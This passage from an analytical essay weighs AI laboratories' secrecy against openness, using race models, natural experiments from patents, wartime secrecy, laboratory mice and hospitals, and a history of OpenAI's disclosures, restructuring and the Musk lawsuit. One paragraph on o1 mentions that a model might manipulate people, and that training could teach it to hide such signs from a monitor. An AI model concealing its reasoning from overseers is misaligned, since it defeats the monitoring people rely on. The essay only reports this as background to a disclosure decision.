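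Secrecy widens the gap slowly. If the leader suddenly became more secretive and the diffusion rate fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the gap would take almost three years to grow from 8 units to 12, halfway to its new level of 16. Secrecy can also slow the leader's own research. If researchers left because of it and the leader's own rate dropped from 10 to 8 units a year, the gap would settle at 8 units again, so secrecy would not have increased the laboratory's lead.

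A lead also determines how long the leader can stop. When it does, the follower has less and less left to learn, so catching up takes longer than the original lead would suggest. Gan shows that with constant rates it takes

ln(1 + diffusion rate × gap / follower's own rate) / diffusion rate,

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the follower needs about 12 months when the diffusion rate is 0.5 and about two years when it is 0.25. But if the leader halves diffusion only on the day it stops, the gap is still 8 units and the follower needs about 14 months. A laboratory that wants time for a pause would have to start guarding its methods years earlier, when the danger might still look remote.

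In Gan's full model, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months. The six- and 12-month figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, and Gan presents them as an illustration. They imply that about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, but nobody measured that share. In the constant-rate version of the model, the share falls from 94% to 58% when the original lead is increased from four months to eight.

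A laboratory's publication policy controls only part of this diffusion. Rivals also hire the laboratory's staff, study its products, train models on the outputs of its models (distillation) and sometimes steal from it. Withholding papers would by itself halve the diffusion rate only if half of what the follower learns came from papers.

### Using a lead for safety

A leader could use a longer lead to test a model for longer, accept a slower but safer design, or pause. Gan estimates how much a pause might help in a pessimistic scenario where the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both sides race at full speed. If the leader pauses all but its safety research for 12 months, the chance falls to 29%. With half as much diffusion, it falls to 25% with the same pause, and to 18% if the leader uses the extra time to stay paused for about 15 months. The exact percentages mean little because the scenario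 assumes so much danger. But more than half of the benefit from reducing diffusion comes from the longer pause, and that part would disappear if the leader used the extra time to sell more products.

In the race model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it can't use it for anything else. A real company could also use its lead to raise prices or win customers. A nonprofit's board could in principle give up that revenue more easily, since it couldn't distribute the money as profit anyway. If so, legal form might affect how a laboratory uses its lead more than how it keeps it.

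Governments may want the lead too. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a possible US national project that would race to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. They consider the project too dangerous because it could lead to war, an AI that nobody controls or an authoritarian seizure of power, and they would prefer an international halt. Even a halt would require some secrecy. Their research agenda for one includes protecting algorithmic secrets, presumably because anyone who broke the halt could use a leaked method.

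### What secrecy hides

Critics of secrecy point out that it also keeps outsiders from seeing what is dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe, despite their doubts about publication, acknowledge that openness lets people see some of what laboratories are doing, which people need to hold them accountable. Bostrom explains why outsiders might be especially useful for safety. A developer soon finds out if its model can't do a task, but it can wrongly believe for a long time that a model is safe because nothing happens to show otherwise. If developers tend to be optimistic, they will therefore misjudge safety more than capability.

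Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that when progress came mainly from training ever larger models, governments could identify the leading developers by their use of chips and electricity, without the laboratories' help. Improvements from new methods are harder to see from outside, particularly if the laboratory keeps them secret.

Secrecy may also concentrate power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of a few people controlling the creation of human-level AI and choosing its values. Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI and said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

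Whether publication spreads power depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, publishing algorithms gives an advantage to whoever can buy the most computers, usually large companies and governments. Anthropic's spending on computing suggests that this is roughly the present situation, and that a university couldn't compete even with every published method.

Openness helps small groups if ideas are scarce, as Bostrom shows with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. In the model, building an AI takes three key ideas, and a researcher working alone has about a 10% chance of finding any one of them in the time available. A team of ten has about a 63% chance of finding each. If both must find all three ideas themselves, the team is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are already public, it is less than seven times as likely. Openness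 would then make it easier for a small, unknown group to get ahead of everyone, which is hardly what people hope for when they recommend openness as a way to spread power.

Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a laboratory's safety work and supervise its plans and goals without learning all its technical details. This addresses much of the concern about hidden danger. It does less to limit concentrated power, because the laboratory still owns the model, and supervisors can only object to the laboratory's actions unless they have the authority to stop them.

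### Publishing only safety research

One compromise is to publish research that makes AI safer and withhold research that makes it more capable. This would make rivals less dangerous and let the leader keep its lead.

In the race model's earlier example, two bitter rivals who can see each other's capabilities face a 42% risk of disaster. Suppose one of them publishes a method that halves the speed a team has to give up for any level of safety. Teams then gain less by dropping precautions, and the risk falls to 23%. But if the paper also helps the weaker team build a better model and halves the spread between the teams' capabilities, the risk returns to 42%. In this example, publishing reduces the risk only if it cuts the speed given up for safety by a larger factor than it cuts the spread in capabilities.

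Many papers would advance both safety and capabilities. In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer, which makes it better behaved and also easier to sell. A technique for finding out why a model makes false statements could help a rival build a more accurate one. For this reason, Bostrom approves of openness about safety methods only if they don't reveal too much else. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with misuse, where an attacker can study a detection system's design to learn how to avoid it. They cite the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news. The team found that articles its own detector missed the first time were harder to catch afterwards.

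The laboratory itself usually decides which of its papers count as safety research. It has an incentive to present commercial secrecy as caution, and to call an impressive result safety research if publishing it would attract recruits. Even a sincere laboratory may misjudge, because, as Bostrom remarks, most groups will probably consider themselves exceptionally safety-minded whether or not they are. A laboratory could withhold everything by default, as MIRI chose to do with its own research, but then other developers would also lose the safety methods they need.

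Shevlane and Dafoe mention the option of sharing some knowledge only among scientists. This could keep a dangerous method from criminals for a while, but it would do little to slow a race, because the scientists best able to use the method work for the laboratory's competitors.

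## Natural experiments outside AI on ownership and disclosure

Nobody can make a randomly chosen half of laboratories publish their methods, which would be the most direct way to test whether publication helps rivals. But a law, a war or a deal between two organisations sometimes creates similar conditions by accident, which economists call a natural experiment. An outside event changes the rules for one group and leaves a similar group alone, for reasons largely unrelated to how either group would otherwise have developed.

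Researchers then usually compare how much each group changed. Suppose a new law applies only to American inventions. Citations to them rise from 10 to 13, while citations to similar European inventions rise from 10 to 12. Two of the three extra American citations would probably have come anyway, so the researchers attribute only one to the law. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

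AI has no natural experiment on ownership or disclosure, because laboratories choose their own legal forms and publication policies, usually while much else is changing. There are also so few leading laboratories that a law covering only some of them would leave little to compare. The nearest evidence comes from studies of inventors, biologists and hospitals.

### Earlier publication of patents

In 2000, American inventors could keep a patent application secret until the patent office granted it, which took about three and a half years on average. A new law then required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate in *Patent Publication and Innovation* that this brought disclosure forward by about 1.5 years. Their 2022 working paper, the source of the detailed figures below, gives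 an estimate of about two years.

The study covered 316,563 American patents filed between 1998 and 2003 whose owners had also applied to patent the same invention in Europe. The European office had always published applications at 18 months, so the European "twin" indicates what would have happened without the new law. The American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years than their twins did, and their first few citations came 25% to 29% sooner.

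Inventors also seem to have duplicated less work. Hegde and colleagues measured how closely each patent resembled later ones from other owners in the same field. The closest matches became about 2% less similar, while the typical pair became 12% more similar. Both changes are consistent with inventors using early publications to avoid repeating a rival's work and to borrow ideas from further away.

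CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*, a summary of the research, reports that listed companies in fields where patents had previously stayed secret for longest raised their research spending after the law requiring earlier disclosure. Disclosure about 16 months earlier was associated with a 4% increase in spending. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had warned the US Senate that early disclosure would stifle new inventions, according to the same summary. The result for listed companies may not apply to small inventors, whom critics of the law were most worried about.

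The European twins were already public, so the study measures only the effect of publishing the same invention again in America. Republishing still had an effect, which suggests that public information can be hard to find. The results for Japanese twins, which were published in Japanese, support this explanation. The wait for a first citation fell by 37% relative to Japanese twins and by 20% relative to European ones in a comparable calculation. Moving an AI method from complete secrecy to a public paper in English could therefore have a larger effect than the patent law did.

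Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, since a patent can cite an earlier one that its inventor never read. Part of the shorter wait is automatic, because nobody can cite an application before it appears. In the first three years after disclosure, the American patents received fewer citations than before, relative to their twins. Hegde and colleagues explain that, over short periods, their method favours the older patents because it starts counting when the office grants them, when patents also tend to attract attention.

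The finding that disclosure speeds up follow-on work probably applies to AI, but the finding about research spending is less likely to. Once the office grants a patent, its owner can demand reasonable royalties from people who used the invention after its publication. *Early Disclosure and Patent Value* (Kadowaki and Nagaoka, 2024) adds that early publication helps applicants establish that they were first. Applicants who still preferred secrecy could opt out of early publication by giving up patent protection abroad, and 8.6% of successful applicants did. A laboratory that publishes a training method gets credit for it but usually can't charge rivals who use it.

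AI also moves faster. The 18-month wait that counted as early disclosure for patents is three times the six-month lead that Gan assumed for the front-runner in his model. A laboratory could therefore publish everything after 18 months and give away very little of its lead.

### Secrecy orders in wartime

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied a change in the opposite direction. During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Anyone who disclosed one risked up to two years in prison, and the office withheld the patent for as long as the order lasted. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

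Officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret, and those patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. A simple comparison would therefore make secrecy appear to help diffusion, so Gross used differences in how long the secrecy lasted. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in early 1945 only for months. He compared each secret patent with unrestricted patents from the same field and year, then checked whether the difference depended on the filing date.

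Across all patents, he found that secrecy had no significant effect on whether later inventors cited them. He found an effect only among owners who had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Secrecy may have made no detectable difference to contractors' patents because contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers.

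The missing citations were mostly from inventions filed three or four years after the secret one, and the gap then faded. Long secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years, but not permanently. It also kept the ideas from spreading while it lasted. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that their use in books and other patents jumped in 1945, compared with new words from patents that had not been secret.

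The orders also changed what firms worked on. When the secret share of a firm's wartime applications in a field was 10 percentage points higher, the firm was about 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent anything in that field between 1946 and 1950. Small firms reacted more strongly, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues included almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but about 10% of those from other patents.

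The citation result is fragile because it depends on analyzing non-contractors separately. The citation data also omit follow-on inventions patented before February 1947, when American patents began listing citations. Gross argues that this omission should affect secret and ordinary patents of the same age similarly.

The harm to firms is weak evidence about AI laboratories, because the orders took away patent rights and often sales as well as the freedom to publish. A laboratory that keeps a training method secret can still use it in its products. The delay to outsiders is a closer parallel, but it may be shorter in AI. AI researchers often change employers and take what they know with them, whereas wartime engineers could not legally take a secret invention to a competitor.

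### Easier access to laboratory mice

In the late 1990s, academics who wanted to use certain genetically engineered mice needed costly licences from DuPont, which controlled patents on two of the techniques for making them, Cre-lox and Onco. They also had to report to DuPont on their research every year. The company then signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency. After that, academics only had to fill out a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association.

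Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared research that built on these mice with research that built on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Follow-on research increased significantly, mainly because scientists explored a wider range of questions. The published version also reports that new researchers entered the field, and that scientists did not create fewer new mice as a result.

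The agreements resemble the release of a model's weights more than the publication of a method, because the techniques were already known and the agreements made their products cheaper to use. A university group with a published model can likewise run experiments it could not otherwise afford. The study therefore gives some support to the claim that open weights lead to more varied research.

The DuPont agreements give much less evidence about rivals catching up, because they helped academics rather than companies competing with DuPont. The steady supply of new mice is some evidence against the fear that openness discourages invention, but the same might not hold where developers depend on selling access to what they make. The comparison could also mislead if the mice covered by the agreements happened to suit questions that were becoming popular anyway.

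### What scientists will give up to publish

The economic case for companies letting researchers publish rests partly on the idea that researchers accept lower pay in return. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested this by comparing job offers made to the same person, using biologists who had recently finished their doctorates. Comparing different people would be misleading because the best scientists may receive both higher salaries and more freedom. If one firm offers a biologist $100,000 without the right to publish and another offers her $75,000 with it, her ability can't explain the difference.

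On average, firms that let scientists publish paid 25% less. That figure comes from the working-paper version of Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, and the published abstract reports the same negative relationship without a number. The result held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended heavily on comparing job offers made to the same person.

This is not strictly a natural experiment, since no outside event decided which firms allowed publication. Firms that allowed it might also have offered better colleagues, more interesting projects or greater job security, any of which could make up for lower pay. The 25% is best read as the pay given up for a more academic kind of job that includes publishing.

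A laboratory's decision to publish depends heavily on the size of the discount. The earlier illustrative calculation assumed a 10% discount, which made publishing worthwhile up to $2 billion of revenue. A 25% discount would raise that threshold to $5 billion, still far below the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Two other factors suggest that the discount may be smaller in AI. A researcher who owns shares in a laboratory gains personally when secrecy protects its lead, unlike a biologist on a fixed salary. A laboratory that stops publishing also doesn't need to persuade the average researcher to stay, because it can hire people who never cared much about publishing, at little or no extra cost.

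### Hospitals that became for-profit

For ownership, the closest comparison is with American hospitals that gave up nonprofit status. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha studied 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010. They compared the two years before each conversion with the two years after, and did the same for 631 hospitals that had not converted (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds*). The unconverted hospitals were matched to the converted ones (HealthDay, *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins*, 2014).

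The hospitals that converted to for-profit status improved their profit margins more than the others did. The researchers found no difference in death rates, in how well hospitals followed recommended treatment, or in the proportion of poor and minority patients. In the Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha called the focus on ownership "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

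But the hospitals that converted weren't a random sample. They had been struggling as nonprofits, and most conversions involve joining a larger group with more bargaining power over suppliers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals that switch to for-profit status do not harm patient care*. Better management could have improved care while the pursuit of profit made it worse, leaving no visible change overall. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* also reports that earlier data, on conversions in the 1990s, generally suggested higher margins but also higher mortality.

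Comparing nursing homes before and after a change in ownership type can be misleading. In America and Sweden, homes that became for-profit did worse afterwards on some measures of quality, according to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*. Homes that changed from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved afterwards, but they had already been improving before the change, so it can't fully explain their improvement.

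The effect of ownership may also depend on what researchers measure. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing levels were unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that heart attack patients at for-profit hospitals were more likely to be readmitted within 30 days, although slightly fewer died during their first stay (6.26% against 6.53%). Neither comparison covers the same hospitals before and after a change between nonprofit and for-profit status, so other differences between the hospitals could explain the results.

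In Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, nonprofit status matters most where nobody can verify quality. Regulators count hospital deaths and check whether patients receive standard treatments, so even a profit-seeking owner has reason to keep those results good. Nobody similarly checks whether an AI laboratory publishes what it discovers. A hospital also gains little by hiding how it treats patients, unlike a laboratory that is ahead of its competitors.

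The hospital study is therefore only weak evidence that a laboratory could change its legal form without becoming less open. After converting, a laboratory could keep releasing equally good models with equally detailed test scores but stop publishing its most useful methods.

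## OpenAI's documents: promises of openness and changes of structure

OpenAI changed its legal form in 2019 and again in 2025. If legal form determines how much a laboratory discloses, OpenAI should have become noticeably more secretive after one of those changes. The dates are easy to establish, partly because OpenAI and Musk each published private emails during their court fight.

| Date | Structure and money | Disclosure |
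|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Founders announce a nonprofit | They encourage researchers to publish and promise to share any patents |
| January 2016 | – | A founder, Ilya Sutskever, writes privately that OpenAI should later become less open |
| April 2018 | – | In its Charter, OpenAI predicts that it will publish less |
| February 2019 | – | OpenAI describes GPT-2 in a paper but holds back the full model |
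| March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company | – |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | – |
| November 2019 | – | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 |
| May and June 2020 | – | OpenAI publishes a detailed paper on GPT-3, then sells access to it |
| March 2023 | – | OpenAI reports on GPT-4 without explaining how it built the model |
| September 2024 | – | OpenAI hides the reasoning of its o1 model |
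| August 2025 | – | OpenAI releases two models with open weights |
| October 2025 | The company becomes a public benefit corporation; the Foundation controls it and holds about 26% | – |
| June 2026 | OpenAI files confidentially to list its shares | – |
| October 2026 | – | OpenAI publishes mathematics written by an unreleased model |
| December 2026 | Newspapers report a tax filing that puts the Foundation's holdings at $167 billion | – |

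### What the founders promised

OpenAI's founders announced the nonprofit on 11 December 2015. They wrote that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that they would share any patents with the world. In the certificate of incorporation they had filed in Delaware a few days earlier, they wrote more cautiously that the organisation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

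Neither document obliged OpenAI to publish anything in particular. A laboratory can encourage its researchers to publish and still block a paper, and nobody defined when open source was applicable. The promise about patents was firmer but mattered less, since laboratories have little reason to patent training methods.

Within weeks, Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led the research, wrote privately that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He was replying on 2 January 2016 to Musk, who had forwarded an essay whose author feared that open research would help a reckless developer build dangerous AI. Sutskever took the "open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything for the time being, because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered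 "Yup" to his message.

In January 2016 OpenAI had no product and no outside investors, so its founders were discussing secrecy before they had a commercial reason for it. Sutskever gave safety as the reason for closing and hiring as the reason for staying open. Hiring is also the main reason economists give for why companies publish. But this was one email among four people, and at least one of them, Musk, had already considered a company, suggesting in November 2015 that an ordinary corporation alongside a nonprofit would probably be better. Recruits and donors who had read the public announcement learned about Sutskever's email only when OpenAI published it in March 2024.

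OpenAI stated the same idea publicly in its Charter in April 2018. It wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It gave no commercial reason for publishing less, and it planned to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards.

By then, though, the founders had been arguing about money for months. In September 2017 Musk, unhappy that OpenAI might abandon its nonprofit structure, emailed Altman and others, "I've had enough" (Fortune, 2025). Early in 2018 Musk himself proposed taking control, either by holding a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The other founders refused, and he left the board that year. Whoever drafted the Charter probably knew that OpenAI would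 soon need investors, and that investors might not want it to publish everything.

### A withheld model, then a detailed paper

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and released a version less than a tenth of its size. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam.

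OpenAI then released a larger version with about 350 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse, and in November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of any. Other researchers had built similar models by then, so withholding the full model longer would have achieved little.

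OpenAI published most of the insight behind GPT-2 the day it announced the model. In the paper, its researchers described the model's design and how they had gathered its text from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. A competitor with enough computers could start building its own version at once, before OpenAI released the weights that a spammer without technical skill would need.

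In February 2019 OpenAI had nothing to sell, so it can't have been withholding GPT-2 to protect existing revenue. Some researchers suspected that it wanted publicity, since a model supposedly too dangerous to release attracts more attention than one anybody can download. OpenAI was also about to look for investors, and it announced its capped-profit company 25 days after it announced GPT-2.

OpenAI said at the time that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff over the following years. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The research moved to the company almost immediately. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

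OpenAI continued to publish its methods after it took investors' money, at least at first. In January 2020 its researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how performance improves as a developer adds parameters, data and computing power. These measurements would have been very useful to a rival deciding how large a model to train. In May 2020, 14 months after announcing the company, OpenAI published a 75-page paper on GPT-3. It listed the number of layers, the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the parameters) and other settings for eight models of different sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters. It also gave the proportions of the training text, about 60% of which came from a filtered copy of the web. However, OpenAI did not release the weights or the full dataset, and it did not identify two collections of books that it had used.

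OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 two weeks later. It said it chose this over releasing the weights because sales would help pay for its research, most outsiders would struggle to run such a large model, and it could cut off customers who misused the service. In September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Others built comparable models from the published method, but they had to pay for the training themselves.

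### GPT-4, o1 and a return to open weights

OpenAI stopped explaining its methods when it released GPT-4. The model's technical report of March 2023 is about 100 pages long and consists mostly of test results and an assessment of risks. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". That week Sutskever told The Verge, a technology news site, that competition was the more pressing reason for the moment, although he expected safety to become more important as models grew more powerful. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past.

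OpenAI's legal form had not changed recently, as the capped-profit company was already four years old when the report appeared. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and its rivals were now hurrying to release their own chatbots. In March 2022, OpenAI had still published a paper on learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT.

The details that OpenAI left out also suggest that competition mattered. Somebody who wants to write fraudulent emails gains nothing from knowing which chips OpenAI used, because he can't afford to train a model of that size, but Google can. A laboratory can also worry about rivals for safety reasons, however. OpenAI's description of GPT-4's risks included the possibility that competition would lead developers to lower their safety standards, the danger that Armstrong and his co-authors modelled. OpenAI might therefore have published the same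 report whether it wanted to slow a race or protect its revenue.

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, the text in which o1 works through a problem before answering. This text is a large part of why o1 did better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. OpenAI's reasons for withholding it were user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model. It wanted to read the raw text for signs that o1 was, for example, trying to manipulate somebody. Training o1 to keep the text polite might have taught it to hide such signs, so OpenAI left the text unpolished and didn't want to show it to customers.

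OpenAI also had a competitive reason to hide o1's reasoning, since a rival could have collected millions of examples of it and trained its own model on them. Hiding the text made this distillation harder, but other laboratories still built models that reason in much the same way.

In August 2025, however, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone could download and modify them, use them commercially and read their full chain of thought. OpenAI described their architecture but did not release the training data. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a better model, without releasing its weights.

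Altman had said in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. Competition seems to have made OpenAI more open in this case. Once customers can download a good model from DeepSeek for free, OpenAI loses little by releasing a free model of its own, as long as that model is weaker than the ones it sells.

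In October 2026 OpenAI published a set of mathematics manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. Mathematicians can check and use the results, but rivals learn only that such a model exists and roughly what it can do. Bostrom warned that this kind of openness could intensify a race.

### Does the timing fit?

OpenAI made its decision about GPT-2 before it adopted the capped-profit form, so the new form can't have caused that decision unless OpenAI was anticipating the change. The change also clearly didn't immediately end the publication of detailed papers.

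But the order of events looks different for weights than for methods. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 but completed it eight months after announcing the company. GPT-3, in 2020, was the first of its main language models whose weights it never released. That was about a year after Microsoft invested, and it coincided with OpenAI's first attempt to earn money from a language model. These dates are compatible with the idea that investors made OpenAI more closed about weights.

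The changes of legal structure explain OpenAI's publication of methods much less well. OpenAI kept publishing its methods for about three years under the capped-profit structure, and stopped with GPT-4, 31 months before its legal form next changed. Better explanations are that OpenAI had a product with millions of users and many new competitors, since both arrived in the months just before the GPT-4 report. This matches the prediction that labs become less open once they have revenue and rivals.

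Fear of misuse also doesn't fully explain what OpenAI chose to publish. It could explain why OpenAI delayed GPT-2, but GPT-3 was far more capable and OpenAI described it in more detail. OpenAI may have considered a paper less dangerous than a set of weights and withheld only the weights. That is plausible for 2020, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI later withheld GPT-4's size and hardware, unless its concern had shifted from criminals to other developers.

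Legal form may also have affected openness after a delay. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026). That is more than 370 times the nonprofit's total expenses in 2018. OpenAI could hardly have raised that much from donors, and without investors it might never have had a product worth protecting. On this account, forming the company in 2019 made later secrecy possible and perhaps likely, even though OpenAI kept publishing papers for a while.

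Sutskever's email and the Charter suggest that OpenAI would have published less as its models became more powerful even if it had remained a pure nonprofit. But it would probably also have fallen behind, and a laboratory that is behind has fewer methods worth hiding. A single laboratory's history can't separate these possibilities, particularly when its founders discussed creating a company for about two years before they announced one.

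The October 2025 restructuring is too recent to draw many conclusions from. OpenAI released its open-weight models about twelve weeks before the restructuring and the mathematics manuscripts about a year after it. The company had stopped describing how it trained its best models long before, so the restructuring could reduce its openness only a little further.

### What the 2025 agreements and the tax filings add

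OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the new structure. Both obtained a commitment that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

Because of this commitment, the agreements support withholding research for safety reasons somewhat more than they support openness. A director who wants to withhold a dangerous method can treat the decision as a safety question and ignore what the method might earn, but one who wants to publish a useful method must weigh the mission against shareholders' interests as usual, unless publishing it would itself make AI safer.

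The Foundation's finances may have the same effect. The New York Times obtained the Foundation's 2025 tax filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. The Foundation began the year with about $14 million and ended it with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, which made it the largest American charity by estimated assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

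The Foundation's $41 million in giving is small next to its $167 billion in assets, but it received its new stake only in late October, and shares in a private company are hard to spend. Its giving has grown since. In March 2026 it pledged to grant at least $1 billion over the next year, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* reports that by December it had approved commitments of that size and paid out several hundred million dollars.

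Nearly all of this giving depends on the price of OpenAI's shares. If publishing a valuable training method reduced that price by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion, more than its whole pledge for the year. The non-distribution constraint stops its directors from taking the money for themselves, but they may still want it for medical research, so the constraint does little to remove the temptation to withhold the method.

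Donors who care about openness have little influence either. WTOP News found that the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024. A charity that relied on yearly gifts would risk losing them if it broke a promise to publish, but OpenAI's nonprofit would have almost nothing to lose in gifts. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor interviewed by WTOP, cautioned that tax forms are poorly suited to showing whether OpenAI is pursuing its charitable purpose. The forms record money, not whether the product serves humanity or what a laboratory discovered and chose not to publish.

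The company's need for money has also kept growing. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a share listing, which lets the regulator review its draft prospectus before the public sees it. OpenAI had hoped to list by the end of the year but now expects to do so in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

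Investors had become more hesitant. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it had lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Exame reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its most recent quarter. A laboratory in this position has a strong reason to reassure investors that its methods are hard to copy, whatever its parent nonprofit would prefer.

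### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuits might have established whether OpenAI had a legal duty to be open, and the first came closest. He filed it in a California state court in February 2024 and asked, among other things, for an order that OpenAI continue making its research and technology available to the public. He dropped that suit in June and filed another in federal court in August. By the time of the trial, the dispute was mainly about ownership and money. Musk was asking for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

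His central claim was breach of charitable trust. When people give money for a stated charitable purpose, the recipient has to use it for that purpose. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he argued that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to donate by promising that it would remain a nonprofit, then enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. (A ruling in 2025 put his donations at more than $44 million.)

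OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had made a binding promise to keep OpenAI purely a nonprofit, and that developing advanced AI required far more money than a charity could raise, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports. They said Musk had left because he didn't get his way and had never given the $1 billion he had promised, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. They also questioned his motives, since he had founded a competing laboratory, xAI, in 2023. In February 2025 OpenAI rejected his $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets, Fortune (2026) reports.

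Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified for OpenAI that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, partly because it had created around $200 billion of value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That defence is strong if a charity's purpose is to accumulate resources for good causes, but weaker if the purpose included sharing technology with the public, because a valuable stake in a secretive company does not replace published research.

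Both sides could cite documents on openness. Musk had the founding announcement and the certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI had the 2016 email exchange in which Sutskever proposed to stop sharing the science at some point and Musk agreed. That exchange makes it hard to argue that the other founders misled Musk about publication, although it is little evidence of whether they misled him about profit.

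In March 2025, before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring and called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). She thought the founders' emails were highly suggestive of altruistic motives but not enough by themselves to justify an injunction. She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

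She later kept California's memorandum with OpenAI and Delaware's letter raising no objection out of the trial. No officials from either state were there to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined anyone about what the two attorneys general had agreed to and why.

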